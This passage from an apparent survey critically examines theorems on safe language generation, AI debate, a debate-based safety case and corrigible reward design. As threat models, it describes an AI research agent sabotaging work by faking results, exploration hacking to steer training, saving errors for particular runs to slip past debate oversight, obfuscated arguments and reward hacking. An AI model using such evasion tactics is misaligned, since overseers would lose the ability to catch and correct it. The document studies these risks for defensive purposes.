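Bengio and colleagues tested the effect of $\alpha$ in a simulated game. An agent chooses among ten actions for up to 25 steps, and the game ends in an explosion if a reward exceeds a threshold. There are 1,024 theories with equal prior weights, so a 95% guarantee requires $\alpha$ to be below about 0.00005. With $\alpha$ near zero, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With $\alpha$ near 1, it blocked few actions and the agent often died. At large values of $\alpha$, the guardrail still overestimated the risk of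 most actions, but it usually underestimated the risk of those with a 50% chance of causing an explosion. A designer who checked only how often the estimates were high enough could have missed these underestimates.

No choice of $\alpha$ helps if the true hypothesis isn't in the class, and Cohen and colleagues think that in many contexts it won't be. Szita and Szepesvári (2011), in *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, describe the assumption that the class contains the true hypothesis as a major limitation of KWIK and study a version without it. Bengio and colleagues note that if the true theory is missing and the data are independent, the learner's beliefs will concentrate on the theories closest to the truth. But closeness is averaged over the data, so a theory can be very close to the truth and still be wrong about the one command that deletes the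 backups.

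## What do theorems on language generation say about safe output?

A learner that must predict the one right answer may be wrong whenever its hypotheses disagree. A system that writes text usually has many acceptable options, so it can pick one that all its plausible hypotheses allow. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) proved that this can make it much easier to produce valid text than to work out which texts are valid.

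### Generating without identifying

In this model, a language is any infinite set of strings, such as all programs that compile. The generator has a list of candidate languages and can check whether a given string belongs to a given candidate. An adversary picks one candidate as the target and lists its strings one at a time, in any order, eventually including every one. After each example, the generator outputs a string. It succeeds if, from some step on, every output belongs to the target and hasn't yet appeared as an example. The generator sees no examples of invalid strings and isn't told whether its outputs are valid.

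Suppose there are two candidates, "all strings" and "all strings of even length". A generator that has seen only even-length strings can't tell which is the target, but it can output another even-length string, which is valid either way. In 1967 Mark Gold had shown that a learner that must name the target can fail forever, even with simple collections of languages. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that a generator can succeed for every countable collection, meaning every collection that fits on a list $L_1, L_2, L_3, \dots$

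One obvious method, generating from the first listed candidate that fits the examples, can produce invalid strings forever. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) explains that the method is appealing because the target is somewhere on the list, so the generator should reach it eventually. But if "all strings" comes first, no example will ever contradict it, and the generator can keep outputting odd-length strings even if only even-length ones are valid.

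### Three grades of success

Raman, Li and Tewari (2025), in *Generation through the lens of learning theory*, distinguish three grades by what the necessary number of distinct examples may depend on:

| Grade | The number may depend on | Always achievable for |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform generation | the collection alone | finite collections |
| Non-uniform generation | the target | countable collections |
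| Generation in the limit | the target and the order of the examples | countable collections |

The middle grade is a pointwise guarantee. Take the collection of all languages that contain all but finitely many positive whole numbers. After $t$ examples, let the generator output the smallest new number above $t$. Its outputs are valid once $t$ reaches the largest missing number, whatever the order of the examples. But no uniform bound exists. *No-Regret Language Generation* (Li, Raman and Tewari, 2026) points out that for any $T$, an adversary can make the first $T$ outputs all invalid. The adversary never lists a number that the generator has already output, and the target language leaves out exactly those numbers.

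*Private Uniform Language Generation* (2026) restates the result that uniform generation is possible exactly when the closure dimension is finite. For a finite collection of languages, the closure dimension is the size of the largest finite set that is the intersection of some of those languages. Suppose the collection consists of two languages that share exactly 100 strings. The adversary can present all 100 as examples, and the generator must then guess which language is the target. The next example reveals the target, so 101 examples are enough.

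The closure dimension can be very large even for two simple languages. Let both contain every string of up to 100 letters made from $a$ and $b$. The first also contains all longer strings of $a$'s, and the second all longer strings of $b$'s. They share about $2.5\times10^{30}$ strings, so the uniform guarantee starts only after that many examples. *Language Generation in the Limit: Complexity Barriers and Implications for Learning* finds that the necessary number of examples is infeasible for regular and context-free languages, two standard classes in computer science, and for some much narrower classes.

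Raman and colleagues proved that non-uniform generation is possible for every countable collection, as did Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024), in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*. A slightly modified version of Charikar and Pabbaraju's algorithm works as follows after $t$ examples:

1. Start with all strings that haven't yet appeared as examples.
2. Go through the first $t$ candidates in order, skipping any that an example contradicts.
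3. For each of the others, discard the remaining strings that don't belong to it, unless this would leave no strings at all.
4. Output any string that remains.

Suppose the generator has reached the target, $L_i$, on the list but can't apply it in step 3. Then every string common to $L_i$ and the earlier languages that the generator did apply has already appeared. Every example also belongs to all of these languages, so the number of examples equals the number of strings they share. Let $m$ be the size of the largest finite intersection of $L_i$ with any group of earlier languages. After $\max(i, m+1)$ examples, this can no longer happen, and every output is valid. A user can calculate this number for each candidate, but she doesn't know which candidate is the target.

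### Orders and unions

The number of examples the algorithm may need depends on the order of the list. For example, four languages might each contain infinitely many strings of their own, where $A$ also contains the numbers 1 to 100, $B$ contains 1 to 300, $C$ contains 101 to 200, and $D$ contains 201 to 300. In the order $A, B, C, D$, the algorithm may need 101 examples for each of $B$, $C$ and $D$. If $B$ moves to the end, the algorithm may still need 101 examples for $B$, but it needs at most three for each of $C$ and $D$.

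The new order doesn't increase the number of examples any language needs, but eventually no further change can help one language without hurting another. The first language on a list always needs just one example, and any language can go first, so in general no algorithm is best for every target. In *Pareto-optimal Non-uniform Language Generation* (2025), Charikar and Pabbaraju therefore look for algorithms that are Pareto-optimal, meaning that any algorithm that is faster for one target must be slower for another. They achieve this for any finite initial part of the list by sorting the languages as they arrive. They also prove that for some collections, no algorithm can achieve it for the whole list. Choosing the order is much like choosing prior weights, because the designer decides which targets get the early guarantees.

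Two successful generators can't always be combined either. *On Union-Closedness of Language Generation* proves that a collection with a uniform guarantee and one with a non-uniform guarantee can have a union for which no generator succeeds, even in the limit. For example, the first collection can consist of all languages that contain every negative integer, along with any set of positive ones. A generator for this collection can output new negative integers. The second can consist of all languages that contain all but finitely many positive integers and only finitely many negative ones. A generator for this collection can output larger and larger positive integers.

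For the union, an adversary can list positive numbers until the generator outputs a new one. It then never lists that number, lists one more negative number, and repeats the process. If the generator ever stops producing new positive numbers, the adversary keeps listing positive ones, and the target is in the second collection. Otherwise the adversary eventually lists every negative number, so the target is in the first collection, and infinitely many outputs are invalid. This can happen only if at least one collection is uncountable, since the union of two countable collections is countable.

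### Counting invalid outputs

In the example of the two languages with $2.5\times10^{30}$ shared strings, the last mistake can come very late, but a sensible generator makes only one. It outputs shared strings while any are left, and these are valid whichever language is the target. *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* (Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold, May 2026) gives bounds on the total number of invalid outputs, as Littlestone did for wrong predictions.

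For $N$ candidate languages, their generator makes at most $\log_2 N$ mistakes, which is 9 for 1,000 candidates. Each candidate starts with weight 1, and the generator outputs the new string for which the candidates containing it have the largest total weight. When the next example arrives, the generator deletes the candidates that don't contain the example, then doubles the weight of each surviving candidate that doesn't contain the generator's last output. The generator could have output the example, so the candidates containing its output had at least as much total weight as those containing the example. The doubling therefore never adds more weight than the deletions remove, and the total never exceeds $N$. The target's weight doubles with every mistake, so after $M$ mistakes $2^M \le N$. The generator needs no feedback about which outputs were mistakes, and its last mistake still comes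 within the bound set by the closure dimension.

For an infinite list, a similar method makes at most about $3\log_2 i + 0.7$ mistakes if the target is $L_i$, or 30 for the thousandth language. The greedy algorithm has a better bound on when the last mistake occurs, but it guarantees only that there are at most $2(i-1)$ mistakes, or 1,998. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always achieve both the best bound on the number of mistakes and the best bound on the time of the last one. In their hard collection, the generator repeatedly has to choose between a string that only the current language contains and one that all later languages share. If it chooses the shared string, it may make a very late mistake on the current language. If it always chooses the string that only the current language contains, it makes at least $i-1$ mistakes when the target is $L_i$.

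A guarantee for a fixed period of use can exist even where an eventual guarantee is impossible. Li and colleagues divide the possible strings into blocks of 1, 2, 3 and more strings, and consider all languages that leave out at most one string from each block. A designer who knows the system will produce 1,000 outputs can have it choose them without repetition from a block of 2,000 strings, so it makes at most one mistake. A system that runs forever exhausts each block in turn and may make a mistake in every new one.

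### When some valid strings are harmful

Anastasopoulos, Ateniese and Kornaropoulos (2026), in *Safe Language Generation in the Limit*, add a second unknown set, the harmful language. The adversary picks a valid language $K$ from one list and a harmful language $H$ from another, then lists the strings of both, labeled as valid or harmful. The two languages can overlap, since instructions for making a poison can be valid English. The adversary may label a string in the overlap as valid long before labeling it as harmful. The generator must eventually output only new strings that are in $K$ but not in $H$. If there are only finitely many of these, it must eventually output a special symbol, $\perp$, to indicate that it has nothing safe to output.

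In the original problem, the generator could avoid invalid output by switching to a smaller candidate language. When it must also avoid harmful output, the cautious choice is to assume a small valid language and a large harmful one, but excluding the harmful one may leave nothing to output.

Anastasopoulos and colleagues argue that safe generation is at least as hard as identifying a language. A learner with a safe generator can test whether one language contains another by treating the first as harmful and checking whether anything safe remains in the second. It can then sort its candidate languages so that each comes before any larger one that contains it, and guess the first that fits the examples.

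This proof assumes without justification that, by some single time, the examples have ruled out every wrong candidate that comes ahead of the target. Each of these candidates is eventually ruled out, but there may be infinitely many of them and no time by which all are gone. If the argument worked, it would also show that an algorithm can identify arithmetic progressions, because a program can check directly whether one progression contains another. Kleinberg and Mullainathan show that no algorithm can identify them.

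The conclusion that no generator is safe for all collections is still correct, and we can prove it directly with a strategy like one that Anastasopoulos and colleagues use for another theorem. Suppose the adversary starts as if the valid strings were the positive even numbers and the harmful ones were the negative numbers. The generator must eventually output a new even number. The adversary then labels that number and all smaller even numbers harmful, shows one more odd number as valid, and waits for the next new even number. Let the two lists contain every situation that can arise this way. If the generator ever stops outputting new even numbers, the adversary keeps the current situation, and the generator never succeeds. Otherwise, every positive number turns out to be valid and every even number harmful. Odd numbers would have been safe, but the generator has produced harmful output infinitely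 often.

Anastasopoulos and colleagues show that safe generation can be impossible even when both languages are identifiable. Even with full descriptions of the two, no program can always determine whether any safe string exists, because that would solve the halting problem. An oracle that answers this question isn't enough by itself either, but they note that the oracle and identifiable languages together are enough.

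They also prove that safe generation is possible if every valid candidate has infinitely many strings outside every harmful candidate. The generator combines a cautious guess at $K$ with a guess at $H$ that may be too large. For $H$, it can use the first candidate that fits the harmful examples. This was a bad method for valid strings because the candidate may be too large, but overestimating $H$ does no damage as long as infinitely many safe strings remain. The example of the odd and even numbers doesn't meet this condition. If only 1, 3, 5 and the positive even numbers are valid, and all the even numbers are harmful, only three safe numbers are left.

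Even under this condition, the guarantee holds only eventually. Suppose all positive numbers are valid, and the harmful language consists of the negative numbers plus either all the positive even numbers or all the positive odd ones. If the adversary's first billion harmful examples are all negative, a generator that keeps outputting positive numbers has to guess whether the even or the odd ones are harmful. In one of the two cases, at least half a billion of its outputs will be harmful. A generator that stayed silent until it saw a positive number labelled harmful would never output a harmful number. This difference doesn't affect whether a generator meets the definition of success, which covers only what happens after some unstated time.

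Safe generation is also possible if only finitely many valid strings are harmful. Any ordinary generator works, because the adversary must eventually list all of those strings, and they then no longer count as new. Anastasopoulos and colleagues conclude that narrow definitions of safety are "provably achievable in practice". This conclusion is too strong, because with this method the guarantee may not begin until the generator has seen every harmful valid string.

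### From sets of strings to deployed models

These theorems treat validity as membership in a fixed set. *On the Sample Complexity of Language Generation in the Limit* (2026) lists this among its assumptions, and also assumes that the target is one of the candidates. In practice, whether an answer is safe depends on context, since the same information about drug doses may help a nurse but endanger someone who is suicidal. Kleinberg and Mullainathan also study a version in which the output must continue a given prompt. This lets validity depend on the preceding text, but someone still has to define the right set. *Provably Safe Generative Sampling with Constricting Barrier Functions* (2026), which uses a different method to keep outputs inside a set, warns that its theorem doesn't guarantee the set captures what people mean by safety. In preliminary experiments, the formal guarantee held while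 the intended safety property failed.

Only some of the positive results depend on the assumption of clean examples. *Characterizing the Effect of Noise in Language Generation in the Limit* (Li and Zhang, 2026) shows that some collections that allow a uniform guarantee with clean examples don't allow even a non-uniform one if a single example may be false. But countable collections keep their non-uniform guarantee with any finite number of false examples, if the time to success may depend on that number. The paper also cites a result that generation in the limit remains possible for all countable collections only if the share of false examples shrinks to zero. A training corpus in which 1% of the text stays false, however large it grows, doesn't meet this condition. The mistake bound of Kleinberg and colleagues still applies with noise. For $N$ candidates and $M$ false examples, it is $2(M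 + \log_2 N)$. With 1,000 candidates and a million examples, 1% of them false, it allows about 20,000 invalid outputs.

Ignoring computation weakens the positive results much more than the negative ones. Anastasopoulos and colleagues cite work showing that some simple classes of languages may need more examples than any computable bound. Developers also don't train language models with these algorithms, so we can infer little about a particular model from a proof that some generator succeeds. The argument with odd and even numbers, by contrast, holds even for a generator with unlimited computing power.

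The idea of choosing outputs on which the candidates agree carries over best, because it applies to any system that can choose among many acceptable outputs. But it can make the system much less useful. Kleinberg and Mullainathan note that their generator may draw its outputs from ever thinner parts of the target language, and compare this to mode collapse, in which a trained model produces only a narrow range of outputs. A model that wrote only slight variations on one harmless sentence could meet the theorem's guarantee.

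The impossibility of safe generation also suggests that labelled examples of harmful text may never be enough to make a system safe. But the result assumes that an adversary chooses the examples and that the generator can't ask about its own outputs. A developer can choose which examples to label and have people or other systems judge outputs before release. If a judge recognized every harmful string, the system could discard them all, even if it hadn't learned the harmful language. It might then have nothing left to output, so the developer would still need a definition of harm that leaves enough safe output.

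## What do theorems about supervising and aligning capable systems guarantee?

Most of the guarantees so far assume that someone can tell the learner when it is wrong. People may not be able to do this when an AI system writes a program or a research paper that is too long or too difficult for them to check. Several theorems are meant to show that limited human judgement can still keep such a system honest or under control.

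### The debate game

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training AI systems by debate. One system answers a question and defends its answer, another looks for flaws, and a human judge decides who wins. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a debate about a large software change. The debate narrows step by step to which version of a library the company uses, which the judge can check without understanding the rest of the code.

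A dishonest Alice can exploit this design by breaking an easy question into hard ones. Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime when it is the product of two primes. She divides the possible values of the smaller factor into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Both systems can quickly check that the number isn't prime, so they know that one of the ten claims must be false. But to find out which, Bob would have to factor the number, and no known method can do that in a reasonable time. This is the obfuscated arguments problem, which also occurred in experiments with human debaters.

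In the prover-estimator protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Bob estimates probabilities instead of having to find the flaw. In each round, Alice breaks the current claim into $q$ subclaims, and Bob estimates how likely each is to be true. Alice then picks one to break down further and earns a reward for correctly saying whether Bob's estimate for it is too high or too low. Bob's later estimates determine whether she is right, except in the last round, when human judgement does. In the example, Bob can give each range a 90% chance of containing no factor. If Alice bets that one of these estimates is too low, she gains 0.1 with probability 90% and loses 0.9 with probability 10%, so on average she gains nothing.

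An honest Alice must also be able to win, which the theorem guarantees only if her argument is stable. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most $\epsilon$, the conclusion changes with probability at most $\rho\epsilon$. Suppose a claim counts as true if most of 99 studies support it. If 66 do, $\rho$ is about 4. If only 50 do, $\rho$ is 50, because losing any one of them would reverse the conclusion. For a proof in which every step has to be right, $\rho$ equals the number of steps.

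### A Bob for every Alice

The theorem has two halves. If Alice can answer all the subclaims and the argument is stable, an honest Alice gets an expected payoff of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ after $d$ rounds, whatever Bob does. And for every strategy Alice might use, Bob has a reply that holds the average payoff to at most

$$\frac{p}{\rho^{d+1}} + \eta,$$

where $p$ is the share of questions that Alice answers correctly and $\eta$ is a margin that Bob can shrink by computing more. The second half doesn't need stability, so an unstable argument may cost an honest Alice the debate but doesn't help a dishonest one.

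Together the two halves make honesty Alice's best strategy. If Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob then gives nearly the best reply, Alice answers more than a $1-5\epsilon$ fraction of the questions correctly at any approximate equilibrium. This is an average over a fixed distribution of questions, so it doesn't guarantee a correct answer to any particular question. Bob's strategy may depend on Alice's, and training may have to find a new one whenever Alice changes hers.

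The theorem's assumptions are strong. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, $\rho = 4$ and $d = 5$ rounds, it guarantees 95% correct answers only if the arguments are stable on all but about one in 400,000 questions and Alice can answer the subclaims equally often. Nobody can check this for the open-ended questions that debate is meant for. If each claim has $q = 10$ subclaims, the bound on Bob's computation is about $4.5\times10^{22}$ times the length of the question, ignoring constants, although the complete argument has only 100,000 end points. The bound grows like $2^{3q}\rho^{2d}$, so it is lower than the work of checking the complete argument only if the argument is much deeper and $q$ is greater than $\rho^2$, which fails here because $\rho^2 = 16$.

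The main theorem in an earlier preprint was wrong because of how it defined stability. The version of July 2026 corrects it.

### A guarantee for each question

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a stronger guarantee with a simpler protocol. Alice now states which subclaims are true. Bob checks whether the argument is stable, and if it isn't, Alice loses at once. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, with more weight on those that affect the conclusion more. If Alice's conclusion is false, the false subclaims must be numerous or important enough to reverse it, and Bob picks one of them with probability at least $1/\rho$. In the example with 66 supporting studies, at least 17 must be bad, so Bob has at least a 26% chance of choosing one. After $d$ rounds, the judge sees a false claim with probability at least $\rho^{-d}$.

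A single strategy for Bob now works against every Alice on every question, so the guarantee is uniform over both. But with $\rho = 4$ and five rounds, one debate may have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of catching a lie. To catch it with 99% probability, the developer needs about 4,700 debates on the same question, each ending in a human judgement. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do much better on arguments this sensitive if it can only ask people for judgements and not analyse how they reach them. Such a protocol needs at least about 1,000 judgements to be right 99% of the time.

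The theorem also assumes that human judgements are always right. If each had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, an honest Alice would lose about 47 of the 4,700 debates, and a dishonest one might lose only four or five more. A bias shared by the judges would be worse, because running more debates wouldn't average it out.

In both theorems, the reward is for correct answers, but a developer may want more than that. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that debaters can be honest and follow the rules of the task but still disclose information they shouldn't.

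### From equilibrium to a deployed system

These theorems describe what good strategies achieve, but they don't show that training will find such strategies. The proof for prover-estimator debate uses gradient descent to construct Bob's strategy, but nobody could run it because each step needs the true answers. The proof therefore shows only that a strategy of limited size exists. In the newer protocol, Bob follows an explicit procedure, but training still has to produce an honest Alice.

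Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what else a developer would have to show. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by faking results. The agent works in a datacentre with no outside connection for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back a paper. The developer then resets the datacentre. The argument has four main claims:

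1. Training has reached an approximate equilibrium of the debate game.
2. At any such equilibrium, the agent makes errors in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training during deployment keeps the error rate below some $\varepsilon$.
4. With that error rate, the agent can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

The debate theorem supports only the second claim, and even for that claim, Buhl and colleagues have no evidence yet that real questions have stable arguments. For the first claim, their main worry is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training won't reinforce them. Training could then converge even though better strategies remain untried. One proposed test is to freeze Alice and train Bob further. If Alice is already at equilibrium, Alice should lose little from Bob's extra training. They say they don't currently know how to rule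 out exploration hacking.

The third claim is that the average error rate on training questions also holds in deployment, because debates evaluate every action the agent takes and the developer regularly retrains it on the results. The fourth claim is that this error rate limits harm. Sabotage is supposed to take at least $Z$ bad actions, and the developer calculates that the agent won't make that many errors in one run. This works only in a low-stakes setting, where a few errors can't do much damage.

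The calculation needs more than an average error rate, because the errors may be concentrated in a few runs. Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions per run with an error rate of 0.1%, which averages ten errors per run, and sabotage takes 30 errors in one run. If the errors are independent, about one run in four million has 30 or more. If the agent can save its errors for certain runs, as many as a third of runs could have 30. Buhl and colleagues assume that each error is as harmful as possible, and they reset the datacentre to stop runs from coordinating. But resetting doesn't spread errors evenly, because an agent could respond to something in its instructions that appears only in some runs. Retraining isn't a reliable fix either, because the dangerous errors are the ones that the debates miss. The fourth claim therefore requires a limit on the errors in each run, which the debate theorem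 doesn't supply.

Buhl and colleagues don't think the argument is strong with current techniques, and say the third and fourth claims fail in high-stakes settings. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) makes the broader objection that alignment safety cases tend to justify a system after it has been developed, whereas established safety engineering uses them throughout a system's life. This objection applies less to this sketch than to most, because the sketch covers the design of training and continues through deployment.

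Experiments have hardly tested the assumptions. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) notes that most positive results for debate come from settings where the judge can't see reference material that the debaters have. Those judges lack information, whereas the theorems are about judges who lack the time or ability to work through an argument. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studies debate as a source of training rewards, but says its protocol differs from those in the theorems. It adds that the safety-case argument needs assumptions about convergence, exploration and obfuscated arguments.

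### How much must people and AI systems communicate?

Debate assumes that the judge knows what counts as a good answer. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, asks how much communication it takes to agree on this. The model has $N$ agents, some human and some AI, and $M$ objectives, each of which scores every possible state of the world between 0 and 1. The agents start with different beliefs and exchange messages until, with probability above $1-\delta$, any two of them have expected scores within $\varepsilon$ of each other on each objective.

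The most general result is a lower bound. For some objectives and starting beliefs, every protocol needs at least on the order of

$$M N^2 \log(1/\varepsilon)$$

bits, even if the agents are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power. Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is intractable. The formula supports this only if the number of values is astronomically large. For a million values, ten agents and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, it gives about 80 megabytes, ignoring constants. In an online discussion, a reader objected that needing many bits matters less if most of the alignment happens during pretraining, when a model learns from a huge body of text. The reply was that the bound applies wherever the bits come from. The reader agreed but pointed out that the pretraining text contains around $10^{15}$ bits, and that some bits are much cheaper to get than others.

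The number of possible states, $D$, is a more serious obstacle, since a hundred yes/no features already give about $10^{30}$ states. For a narrower class of protocols, in which each message changes beliefs only gradually and the agents first construct a shared prior, the lower bound grows in proportion to $D$. Ideal agents always agree within on the order of $MN^2D + M^3N^7/(\varepsilon^2\delta^2)$ messages. This upper bound is a uniform guarantee, but it is too large to be useful when $D$ is $10^{30}$.

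Real agents have to learn about each other's beliefs by sampling. Nayebi shows that for any protocol in a certain class of sampling protocols, there are two agents whose beliefs differ by only $\nu$ but who need at least on the order of $1/\nu$ samples before they can start communicating. If their beliefs differ over a disaster with a probability of one in a billion, they need at least on the order of a billion samples. Developers who test for rare failures face the same problem.

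Nayebi infers that "reward hacking is globally inevitable", meaning that a system can always exploit some error in its reward, and recommends concentrating on the states that matter most for safety. The recommendation is sensible, but the theorem shows only that samples can miss a rare state, not that a trained system will find and exploit it. Agents can also meet the agreement criterion while missing a rare disaster. If scores range from 0 to 1, a state with a one-in-a-billion probability changes the expected score by at most a billionth, so agents can agree to within 1% without ever considering it.

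Critics may object that neither people nor AI systems are ideal Bayesian reasoners. Nayebi answers that this makes the lower bounds more worrying, because a task that is hard for ideal agents will be at least as hard for real ones. This is a good reply about the agents, but the bounds also concern the hardest objectives and starting beliefs, and ordinary tasks may be much easier. For two agents with limited computing power, Nayebi also calculates a number of steps to agreement that has about 19 trillion digits. This number comes from an upper bound, so it doesn't show that agreement takes that long.

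Even complete agreement wouldn't guarantee safe behaviour, since an AI system could know exactly what people value and not act on it.

### Rewarding an agent for waiting

A designer can avoid the problem of many values by choosing a few that keep people in control. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proposes five rewards for a corrigible agent, meaning one that accepts shutdown and correction. The rewards are for waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. The agent maximizes a weighted sum of them, with weights that prevent success at the task from making up for a safety violation.

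Nayebi considers a single round in which the agent can act, wait for approval or switch itself off, and proves that every optimal policy waits, tells the truth and avoids irreversible effects. In the proof, waiting earns +1 on the most heavily weighted reward component, the other two moves earn −1, and the weights ensure that nothing else can outweigh this difference. So the theorem mostly confirms that the designer has set the weights correctly. It doesn't guarantee that the agent is useful or harmless, since a corrigible agent will do damage if its overseer approves everything.

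A real system would have to learn the rewards, and its planning would be imperfect. Let $\varepsilon_{\text{learn}}$ be the largest error in the learned total reward, and $\varepsilon_{\text{plan}}$ how far the agent's expected reward falls short of the best possible. The probability of a safety failure in one round is then at most

$$C\,(\varepsilon_{\text{plan}} + 4\,\varepsilon_{\text{learn}}),$$

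where $C$ depends on the weights. With weights of 10, 7, 5, 4 and 1, $C$ can be as low as 1, so if both errors are 0.01, the failure probability is at most 5%.

The abstract describes the learning error as a mean squared error, but the theorem needs the much stronger condition that the error is bounded in every possible history. If the learned reward is off by 10 in one history in a million and exact in all the others, its mean squared error is only 0.0001. But $\varepsilon_{\text{learn}}$ is 10, so the bound on the failure probability is at least 40, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. No finite set of tests can establish that the error is small everywhere. Nayebi describes the remaining problem as the ordinary machine-learning problem of data coverage, but ordinary machine learning usually bounds average error.

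The bound gets much worse over many rounds because the agent discounts later rewards by a factor $\gamma$ per round. A late failure hardly lowers its total reward, so a planner with a small total error can still fail often in late rounds. The bound remains proportional to the errors but grows roughly like $\gamma^{-T}$ over $T$ rounds. With $\gamma = 0.05$, going from one round to ten multiplies it by about $5\times10^{11}$.

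A higher $\gamma$ would slow this growth, but the theorem also requires the penalty for a violation now to outweigh anything the agent could gain later. Nayebi says that suitable weights exist for $\gamma$ up to 1/3 at best, and for higher $\gamma$ suggests limiting the size of rewards. But the theorem's conditions can hold only if $\gamma$ is below 1/9, so it covers only agents that value a reward one round later at less than a ninth of its present value. This is because the margin for reversibility must exceed $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the sum of all the weights. The margin is smaller than $\alpha_4$, the weight on the reversibility reward, while the sum is more than $4\alpha_4$ because the three higher weights are each larger than $\alpha_4$.

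Two other parts of the multi-round theorem provide little reassurance. The first bounds the probability that human control gradually erodes even if no safety failure occurs, but after ten rounds the bound still allows about a 95% chance of a nearly complete loss of control. The second guarantees that the agent benefits people overall, but its condition can hold only if the task reward is at its maximum in every round and both errors are zero.

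An adversary could also rewrite the agent's rewards. Nayebi proves that no program can decide, for every such altered agent, whether it will ever violate corrigibility, because such a program would solve the halting problem. Developers can still check a particular agent over a fixed number of steps, but if they sample its behaviour and see no violations, they can't tell whether the probability of a violation is zero or very small.

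In the same online discussion, another reader doubted that an agent maximizing expected reward would ever get past its first priority, because it could always make that one slightly more certain. The reply was that the safety rewards are tests of the current step, that the agent passes the first by waiting, and that only the task reward involves planning ahead. The reader accepted the mathematics but said the hard part is building an AI system that really is this short-sighted about its safety rewards.
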